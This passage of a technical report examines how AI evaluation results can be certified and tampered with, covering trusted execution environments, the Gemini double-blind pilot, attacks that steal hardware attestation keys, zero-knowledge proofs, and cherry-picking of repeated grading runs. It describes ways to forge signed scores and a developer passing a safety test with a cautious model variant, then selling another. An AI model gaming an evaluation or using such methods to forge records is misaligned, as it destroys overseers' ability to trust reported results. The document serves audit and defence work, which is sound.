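1. A TEE starts, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that names the public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
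4. The TEE publishes the overall result and an attestation, then shuts down.

The third protocol is for people who use the model later. A new TEE loads the model and stops if the model's hash differs from the audited model's hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit result.

As with Bicakci's design, the details need correcting. According to the text, the audit's attestation ties the result to the model and the test, but in the pseudocode the hardware signs only the hashes of the model and the test files, and the TEE publishes the result separately. A developer whose model failed 2.4% of the prompts could therefore publish 1.8% next to a genuine attestation. Including the result in the signed data fixes this. Another line decrypts the auditor's files with the developer's key, which wouldn't work, so the pseudocode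 isn't suitable for copying line by line.

The protocol also releases only one overall figure, so nobody can recount the failures. The TEE could also sign the root of a Merkle tree of the 500 results. The auditor, who already has the questions, could then receive the individual results and confirm the 12 failures.

### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum is used to test summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat is used to detect toxic answers. Nitro doesn't support GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs and had to be compressed to fit in memory. They also ran the same compressed model on two servers without a TEE, and the full model on a GPU.

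| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English. The TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary four-core server and the GPU.

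The TEE itself caused little of the difference. With four cores, it was about 10% slower than the unprotected server. It cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine, with half the cores set aside for the rest of the system. The remaining difference came from the lack of a GPU. Accuracy in the TEE was within the range of the two unprotected servers, so the protection doesn't seem to have affected the answers.

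In the safety test, if all 500 answers ran to the limit of 256 tokens, the TEE would need about 19 hours and $7.40 to generate them, while the GPU would need 11 minutes and 15 cents. The cost hardly matters for a one-off test of a small model, but this set-up is too slow for larger models.

Newer GPUs with built-in protection should be much faster. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues guessed that they could bring the overhead down to about fivefold. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the GPUs, and report no measurement of their own. At 5%, a ten-hour grading run would take half an hour longer. An agency should time a run on its own proposals before relying on the 5% figure.

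Large models are harder to protect, regardless of cost. The recent Gemini test described below used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and its designers list protected GPU clusters as their next step.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of a commercial model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The stated aim was to keep Google from seeing the test prompts and the evaluators from seeing the model's weights. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a developer seeing the test prompts to a student seeing the exam questions in advance.

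AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to test the model for content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests ran on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried the method in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

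The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which each side asks the TEE for an attestation, uploads its files and reviews the other side's code. The TEE runs the code only after both sides have approved it, then sends the result to whichever side they agreed on. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers.

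The technical report describes no signature on the results. The TEE's attestation covered its software. The model's answers left the TEE encrypted. AVERI then decrypted them, and its staff graded them outside the TEE, so anyone who reads the scores has to trust AVERI's records.

The secrecy makes tampering harder to detect. Google couldn't see the answers, so it has no log of them for an auditor to compare. If an employee of the evaluator dropped three failures, nothing described in the report would reveal it. Having the TEE sign a hash of each answer would help without revealing the prompts or answers to Google. The signatures would also protect Google against an evaluator who invented failures. The report gives no scores, so there are none to check yet.

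Trask and colleagues report other weaknesses. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted the test without a full inspection. Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the company that made the model and ran the cloud helped vouch for the TEE. A regulator who suspected Google would want to check Intel's and Nvidia's signatures directly.

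The slowest parts of the pilot were the legal agreements and the code review. A review of a separate system, Google's Private AI Compute, took NCC Group (2025) 100 person-days, including 20 for a stage on encryption and attestation. In *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, CENSUS tested the same combination of Intel and Nvidia hardware in Google's cloud and found that basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but that some security problems still needed attention.

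### What cloud providers offer

Most evaluators reach models through a provider's ordinary API, where they can't get an attestation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Google rent out TEEs, but neither offers TEE-protected answers through its main model service, Bedrock or Vertex AI. OpenAI and Anthropic document no such option.

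Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not issue certificates that tie an answer to its input and the model's weights. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but an outside auditor can't use these signatures to verify a score. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have offered tools for evaluating models, but none of these tools signs its results. OpenAI had scheduled its tool to close on November 30, 2026.

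Ansari thinks attested answers would be possible within two to three years if a regulator required them, and blames the delay on the providers' product decisions. Certificates for individual answers are rated as five to ten years away. That seems too long, since the third protocol in *Attestable Audits* already specifies such a certificate and the necessary hardware is on sale.

Microsoft was not part of that review. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. An agency can use such a service if the service's attestation also covers the rubric and the scoring code. Otherwise, the agency can rent a TEE with a GPU and load a model with public weights. Tinfoil (2026) proposes a similar "verifiable clean room" for safety tests, in which the auditor brings the test,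 the developer brings the weights, and both get proof of what ran.

### TRACE

Different chips produce attestations in different formats, which makes auditing harder. TRACE, the draft standard for recording what AI agents ran, puts the evidence into one signed record. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* lists support for Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. The record uses existing formats, including the IETF's format for attestation claims and SCITT for the log entry.

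PyPI also shows a sample record for a payments agent. The fields that matter most for an evaluation are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement |
| policy | Hash and version of the rules for the agent |
| tool_transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript |
| appraisal | Who checked the attestation, and the verdict |
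| transparency | Address of the log entry |
| cnf | A public key |

The sample has no field for the agent's output or for a score. An evaluator could make up for this by generating the "cnf" field's key inside the TEE and using it to sign each score. Each score's record should include the hash of its TRACE record, so that nobody can pair the score with a different TRACE record.

The sample's weights field contains a hash for one of Anthropic's Claude models. A TEE that holds the weights can compute this hash itself, but an agent that calls Claude over the internet can only copy what the provider supplies. In that case, the attestation would prove which agent software ran, but readers would have to trust the provider about which model it called.

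The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute as the format's developers, and counts nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. That count includes automatic downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many organisations use the format. In its announcement, the foundation placed the technical work with the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition.

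Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a TRACE record does not prove that a model's decisions were correct. The record also omits the model's internal reasoning, so an evaluator who wants to protect a grader's written reasons has to sign them with the score. According to the June draft, the specification may change incompatibly before version 1.0, so anyone who adopts it now should store the version number and a copy of the specification with each record.

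## When the hardware can be broken, and proofs that do not rely on it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the signing key from an insider only while the chip's defences hold, and chip makers don't promise that they will hold against someone who can open the computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's technology is designed to protect against hostile software managing the virtual machines, but relies on whoever houses the computer not to attack the hardware. In a cloud data centre, one company usually runs that software and houses the computer, so customers who don't trust its software must still trust it not to attack the hardware. Intel also excludes physical attacks from what its SGX technology is meant to protect against.

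This exclusion is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers and the cloud's other customers, but it suits evaluation records poorly because the suspected insider may own the machine. A grant agency that runs its TEE on a server in its own basement gives its system administrator the access that the chip makers exclude.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak

An attacker who reads a TEE's memory during an evaluation learns the proposals and the rubric, and may find the key that signs that TEE's records. An auditor who hears about the attack can limit the damage by rejecting every record from that one TEE.

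A stolen attestation key does more harm because it can be used to certify other keys. An insider who has one doesn't need a TEE. They can create an ordinary signing key on a laptop, write an attestation that pairs this key with the approved measurement, and sign the attestation with the stolen key. They then write a record giving proposal P-417 a score of 7.1 and sign it with the laptop key. The manufacturer's certificate is genuine, the measurement matches the reference manifest, the nonce is fresh, and the record's signature verifies with the attested key. The record would pass even the corrected version of Bicakci's checks, although no model evaluated the proposal.

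*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, reports that a team of researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements. Intel's standard verification gave it the highest trust level. A checker would have rejected those measurements because they didn't match the manifest, but the team could just as easily have copied approved ones.

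### What researchers have broken

| Attack | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including the ability to corrupt or replay it | Under €50 | Physical |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel 5th-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 EPYC with DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD TEE | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the host's software |
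| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret seed behind a chip's attestation keys | None | Control of the host's software and firmware |

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, describes the access the attack requires as limited. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects all systems with DDR4, the older of the two memory types.

TEE.fail is more relevant to new evaluation systems because it works on DDR5 servers, including those with Intel's TDX. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They took the Intel key from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, so installing every update would not have helped. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library running inside the TEE. An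 evaluation program that signs its scores with that library could lose its record-signing key in the same way.

The attack also undermines protection on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work outside any TEE while presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer. An auditor who sees valid Intel and Nvidia attestations for a grading run therefore can't treat them as independent evidence.

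The attack on Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, uses only software and needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) carried it out on an EPYC 7413, assuming an attacker who fully controls the host computer and can replace its firmware. TEEs are supposed to withstand this kind of attacker, and an agency's system administrator often has this level of control.

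AMD designed its attestation keys to stay secure even if old firmware was broken. Each chip contains a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly to get a key for each firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. A key stolen from old firmware therefore doesn't reveal the keys for newer versions. But Shen and Qin obtained the seed itself, from which anyone can compute the keys for every version, including unreleased ones. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't stop a forger who has a Milan chip's seed.

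Milan is an old design, and according to Shen and Qin, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first part of the attack. But newer chips have had software problems too. Tom's Hardware describes an attack on AMD's EPYC platforms, called Fabricked, that also needs no physical access. It gives a malicious cloud host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and lets the host forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests.

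### How the chip makers responded

Intel considered Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, outside its guarantee and did not plan to issue an official vulnerability number for them. It said that an optional memory integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors provides some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would not stop an attacker who only reads memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

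AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

AMD's response to the Milan attack is harder to defend, because the attack needs no physical access. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first part of the attack a legacy problem that the company fixed in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. Shen and Qin agree that the new firmware is safe, but an attacker can reinstall the old firmware. The 2021 fix relied on the fact that old firmware could not produce keys for new versions, and stealing the seed removes that protection. When Shen and Qin reported the theft in April 2026, AMD replied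 that its internal expert saw no need to act, because the attack depended on the older flaw. An evaluator should therefore reject attestations from Milan processors when the suspect could have controlled the host, whatever firmware version is reported.

### Tying a machine to a data centre

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the building the chip is in. If an insider can't get into a guarded data centre, proof that the TEE ran there would rule out most physical attacks. In *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) suggested that cloud companies publish their processors' identifiers, so that customers could compare them with the identifier in an attestation.

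*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger version that adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component that the cloud company certifies. The system links this evidence to the TEE's attestation, so a checker can confirm that both came from the same computer. A forger with a stolen key and a server at home would lack evidence from a module the cloud company has certified.

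This works for an agency that rents a server from a cloud company with no stake in its grants. The agency's staff can't reach the hardware, and a bribed technician would have to get past guards and cameras. It is much weaker if the cloud company is the suspect. In the Gemini pilot, Google DeepMind's model ran in Google's own cloud, so proof of location would only confirm that the developer's parent company had the machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. That is plausible when the company is only renting out a server, but a developer with a flagship model to sell has a stronger motive to cheat.

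The Proof of Cloud Alliance is building a shared registry that links processors to their physical locations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in the first half of 2026 the alliance relied on people inspecting each machine, and that nobody could yet search the registry. Some cloud services already offer something similar. Amazon signs attestations from its Nitro system, and Microsoft's Azure ties its attestations to a Microsoft certificate. Google's standard Intel virtual machines had no such link to Google at the time, though its container service, Confidential Space, issues a token that Google signs.

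### Endorsement by an organisation

TEE Anchor makes a simpler claim, namely that a particular organisation manages a particular chip. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes two phases:

1. The organisation reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed. It then issues a certificate for that identifier.
2. A checker verifies the TEE's attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the organisation's certificate.

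A key stolen from an outsider's machine fails the comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different chip. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the length of a grading run. The method supports Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm tests used emulated hardware. Intel's own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel's TEEs, and a comparable AMD feature is meant for cloud companies.

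Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The endorsement is therefore only useful if it comes from someone other than the suspect. If the grant agency certifies the server in its basement, the certificate proves only that the server belongs to the agency. A better endorser would be a university computing centre that hosts the server and keeps agency staff out of the room.

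Even a good endorser has to protect the machine all the time, because an insider who steals the chip's key during one visit can use it elsewhere to forge attestations with the right identifier. According to the Ritual developer's essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. A second-hand processor's key could also have been stolen before it arrived, so the organisation should reset the chip's identity before endorsing it, where the chip allows this.

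### Using more than one machine

An agency could run every evaluation in two TEEs and require the results to match. An insider would then have to break both to change the 6.4. The Ritual developer argues that, in general, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy, so each additional operator makes tampering harder. But each additional machine also increases the risk of a leak, because compromising any one of them exposes the rubric and the proposals.

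TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD machines, so buying one of each adds little protection if they are in the same basement. An insider could attack both with similar equipment in two short visits. Using two separate hosting companies offers better protection than using two brands of chip, and an agency can do both.

The results also have to be comparable. Scores vary even between runs that nobody has tampered with, and small differences in arithmetic between processors add to the variation. The agency would have to either fix the random seed and run the same software on the same type of processor, which rules out mixing chip makers, or have the second machine check the first machine's output instead of generating its own.

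### Revoking stolen keys

Chip makers can revoke a stolen key's certificate. Each chip has its own key, so revocation doesn't affect honest users of other chips. But someone has to notice the theft first, and a careful forger leaves few signs. One sign would be two contradictory records with valid attestations from the same chip.

Sakurai recommends that the endorsing organisation withdraw its own certificate immediately, because chip makers may take time to act on a report. On Intel machines, the owner can also reset the chip's identity, which makes endorsements of the old identity useless. Neither step repairs the hardware, so anyone who still has physical access can steal the new key in the same way.

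### Records signed before the break was known

Revoking a key leaves open what to do with records that already rely on it. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *πCreds*, which uses language models in TEEs to issue certificates about people's data. They warn that a certificate from a compromised TEE stays valid, however brief the compromise. They tell checkers to require a minimum platform version, but that doesn't help with flaws that no update can fix.

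The log from the earlier sections is the best evidence of which old records predate the theft of an attestation key. If the hash of P-417's record entered a witnessed log in March 2025, an insider who stole the key in 2026 can't have forged that record. If the record has never left the agency's own storage, the same insider could have written it after the theft and backdated it.

The weakness behind TEE.fail was in the processors from the day they left the factory, and somebody may have found it before researchers published the attack. An auditor should therefore give less weight to the publication date and ask who could physically reach the machine before the record was logged. If only a cloud company's staff could, the record is still good evidence, but if the agency's administrator had the key to the server room, the TEE's signature proves little more than an ordinary signature from the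 agency would.

To prepare for the next break, an agency can store the processor model, firmware version and chip identifier with every record, so that an auditor can quickly find the affected ones. It can also put the root of all its existing records into an outside log now. This stops anyone who steals a key later from adding to the archive, though it won't repair a record that is already false.

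### Proofs that don't need protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation relies on mathematics instead of a chip. It lets an operator prove that a score came from a certain model without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation. They also warn that people often use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short, so a developer who wants to keep its weights secret should check that the proof hides them.

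For the safety test, the procedure would be:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a value that fixes them without revealing them, like a salted hash.
2. The developer runs the model on the 500 prompts.
3. For each prompt, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer.
4. A grading program counts the failures, and a further proof covers its work if the answers are confidential.
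5. Anyone can check the proofs against the commitment, the prompts and the published result.

If the model failed 12 prompts, the developer has practically no chance of making a valid proof that it failed nine. Owning the computer doesn't help, because there is no hidden key to steal.

A much older method for checking matrix multiplication, known as Freivalds' algorithm, shows why checking can be cheaper than computing. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the weights W and the input X are

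```
W = 2 1     X = 1 2     W × X =  5 5
    1 3         3 1             10 5
```

An insider changes the last number of the result from 5 to 6. A checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 4, and does the following:

1. Multiply X by (1, 4), which gives (9, 7).
2. Multiply W by (9, 7), which gives (25, 30).
3. Multiply the claimed result by (1, 4), which gives (25, 34).

The answers differ, so the claimed result is wrong. Fully multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes three million. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong result almost never passes. The checker in this example sees the weights, W, but zero-knowledge proofs use related checks on committed values, so the checker never needs to see them.

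South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They combined proofs of a model's outputs into a statement that the model, with fixed, secret weights, had achieved a given accuracy or fairness score on public data. A customer could later ask for a proof that the model answering their questions had the same weights. The method worked for many types of model but needed too much computation for large ones.

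The amount of computation these proofs require is still the main obstacle. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These systems prove different things on different hardware, so their times can't be used to rank them, and an evaluator should look for newer figures before choosing one.

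At 15 minutes per answer, the 500 prompts would take about five days on one machine. A 256-token answer would take almost 11 hours at 150 seconds per token. A TEE with a GPU is far faster. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than any of these models.

The agency could instead compute a proof only when someone disputes a score. To do so, it would commit to the model's weights and log the hashes of every input and output on the day of the evaluation. An appeal over P-417 would then require one proof rather than 1,000. Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, however, and round the model's weights to fit, so the agency would have to grade the proposals with the rounded model from the start. If it used the ordinary model, the rounded one might give P-417 a different score, and the agency couldn't prove the one it recorded.

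### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that certain weights turned certain inputs into certain outputs. The operator still chooses the weights and the inputs. A developer could commit to an especially cautious version of its model, prove that it passed the safety test, and sell a different version. Customers can detect this only if they get proofs, or at least attestations, for the answers they receive. A proof also doesn't expose an insider who shortened P-417 before the model read it, so the applicant still needs a way to check the input's hash.

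An insider can also try different random seeds until one produces a 7.1, and then prove that run. The rules should fix the seed in advance or derive it from a value the insider can't control, such as the next root of a public log.

The proof must also cover the grader. If a second AI model decides which answers are harmful and the proof covers only the tested model, someone could still change the 12 failures. Proving the grader's work too could double the computation or more. The proof software may also contain errors. A missing condition can let a false proof pass, so someone independent needs to review that software, just as they would review the program in a TEE.

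Finally, the operator has to see the inputs to compute the proof. A developer that proves its own model's results therefore sees all 500 test prompts and could train the next version on them. An auditor who wants to reuse confidential prompts still needs a TEE, preferably in a building that the developer doesn't control.

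## Catching runs that were discarded or repeated

An operator can produce a misleading result that passes every signature, attestation and proof check. AI graders' scores vary from run to run, so the operator can grade a proposal ten times, keep the highest score and delete the other nine. The remaining record is genuine and misleads only because readers assume there was one run.

### The best of ten runs

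Suppose that repeated gradings of proposal P-417 scatter normally (in a bell curve) around 6.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 5.9 and 6.9. The chance of reaching the pass mark of 7.0 follows in four steps:

1. The pass mark is 0.6 points above the average, which is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations.
2. A normal distribution exceeds its average by that much with probability 0.115, so a single run passes about 12% of the time.
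3. A run falls short with probability 0.885, and ten independent runs all fall short with probability 0.885^10 = 0.29.
4. At least one of the ten therefore passes with probability 0.71.

The expected best score takes one more step. The best of n runs is below a given value only if all n runs are below it, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where z is the value's distance from the average in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

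E[best] = 6.4 + 0.5 × ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. For ten runs the integral is 1.54, so the expected best score is 6.4 + 0.77 = 7.17.

| Runs | Chance that at least one reaches 7.0 | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6.40 |
| 3 | 31% | 6.82 |
| 5 | 46% | 6.98 |
| 10 | 71% | 7.17 |
| 20 | 91% | 7.33 |

Evaluators can have honest reasons to repeat a run. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had models score 2,267 UK proposals up to ten times each and averaged the results, because averages of AI scores tend to be more useful than single scores. Averaging also makes cheating less effective. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.16, so P-417's average would reach 7.0 less than once in 10,000 attempts. An insider who repeated the whole set of ten runs ten times could expect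 a best average of 6.64. This protection requires all ten runs to count, and averaging can't correct a grader that is consistently too harsh or too generous.

### How much real graders vary

The standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic but may be too low for grants. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 tasks 50 times each and found a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a 10-point scale. Most answers scored above 9, so the top of the scale may have limited the variation.

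Scores varied more on real grant proposals. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model to score six UK proposals and altered versions of them from 1 to 6. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.89 when the model read the whole proposal at once, 0.94 when it imitated a panel of reviewers and 0.70 when it worked section by section. On a scale of 0 to 10, the lowest of these is equivalent to about 1.4. With that much variation, P-417 would pass a third of the time on a single run and 98% of the time if the best of ten runs were kept.

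However, real scores don't follow a neat bell curve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) rescored 312 outputs three times. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases, but the largest gap was 25 points. With such a grader, repeated scoring wouldn't help most proposals but would help a few a great deal.

Results of AI tests also vary from run to run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same configuration of one agent benchmark 23 times and got results from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the agent varied and partly because the AI grader did. In the safety test, suppose the model has an independent 2.4% chance of failing each prompt. A single run then has about a 34% chance of staying within the limit of ten failures, and the chance that at least one of three runs passes is 72%. Results would vary less if the model tended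 to fail the same prompts every time.

Choosing the best result for each item improves a score more than choosing the best complete run. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning an AI judge unchanged moved the total by about one point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. If a developer ran the safety test twice and kept the better result for each prompt, the independent model above would average less than one failure in 500. The evidence therefore has to cover repeated items as well as repeated runs.

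### Hidden variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested several unreleased models privately, then published only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

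In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. The researchers also submitted one model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

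LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that any company may test privately, and that the margins of error of the two identical models overlapped.

The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because selective reporting works by picking the luckier of two results that differ only by chance. The operators' better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so a rating inflated by luck gradually drifts back towards the true one. A grant score isn't corrected this way, because nobody grades the proposal again after the decision. The variants on the Arena were also mostly different models, so some of the gain from choosing the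 best one was real, whereas all ten runs grade the same proposal, P-417, and any gain from choosing the best run is luck.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), meet only part of that request. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the site publishes the score. But companies can still test unreleased models privately and withdraw them. If they later release such a model, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

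### Testing until a pass

Drug makers face a similar temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test, which is to repeat the test until it passes and then ignore the failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "testing into compliance", and its *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes it as "unscientific and objectionable". The FDA tells laboratories to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it in response to the results. If an investigation finds no laboratory error, the first failure counts and the laboratory has to report it alongside the retests.

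The guidance also warns that averaging can hide a failure. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose, a first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%. That looks like a pass, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. The FDA is more open to the view that a first result of 89.5% was wrong if seven later results are close to 99%, and a company might reasonably conclude this after a full investigation.

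A federal court had reached a similar position in 1993, in a case against the drug maker Barr Laboratories. *Wolin Judgement* states that retesting can't go on forever and that the procedure must set a stopping point in advance. The court left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but noted that passing three of four tests or five of six is not enough to dismiss a failure, while seven of eight might be.

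By that standard, a grant agency couldn't replace a score of 6.4 with a 7.1 from a second run unless it found a specific fault in the first, such as a proposal that lost its last ten pages during conversion to text.

Calling a run unofficial shouldn't exempt it from being logged. Some laboratories injected a sample into the testing machine to see whether it would pass, and stored that result separately from the reported one. *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA never considers such trials appropriate. An agency should similarly do its practice runs on old or invented proposals and log any run on a real one.

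### Publishing the plan first

The easiest countermeasure is to publish a plan before the first run. For the grant evaluation, the plan should contain the hashes of the model, prompt and rubric, the number of runs per proposal, and how the agency will combine the runs and handle crashes and unreadable outputs. The agency puts the plan in a public log and includes its hash in every record. If the agency planned one run per proposal and later produces two for P-417, it has to explain the second.

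A vague plan lets researchers choose how to interpret it after they see the results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay scoring, registered its hypotheses in advance but did not specify how many of four scoring instruments a judge had to succeed on. The best judge succeeded on one. The researchers disclosed both readings of the hypothesis and counted it as unsupported, but a less scrupulous team could have reported a success.

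An insider can also log only the hashes of several plans and later reveal just the convenient one. Publishing the plan in full prevents this. But even a precise, public plan can't show how many times someone ran the evaluation. An insider can promise one run, do ten in secret and submit the record of only one.

### Logging the start of every run

To expose secret runs, the evaluation program has to leave evidence before anyone knows the score:

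1. The program sends the log a start record with the run number and the hashes of the plan and the proposal, and waits for a receipt.
2. It gives the proposal to the model.
3. It logs a salted hash of the output before showing the output to anyone.
4. If the run fails, it logs the error instead.

An auditor then looks for starts without a result. Consistency proofs stop the agency from deleting those start records later.

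The third step matters because an insider who sees a score of 6.4 before the program logs it can cut the power and blame an outage. The plan should therefore require the agency to repeat a failed run under the same conditions, and the auditor should count failures per proposal. One crash in 1,000 evaluations is unremarkable, but nine crashes on P-417 and none on any other proposal would be strong grounds for suspicion.

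Start records don't expose discarded runs if an insider can run the model without the logging program. The insider could grade P-417 ten times on a copy of the system, log a start, wait a minute and then log the best result. A TEE makes this harder if the program that holds its signing key refuses to run without a receipt for the start record, because the secret runs then produce no signed records.

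### Counters that survive a restart

Sequence numbers expose missing records even when the log was unavailable, as long as nobody can turn back the counter that generates them. If the agency submits records 1 to 417 and 427 to 1,009, the auditor can ask for records 418 to 426.

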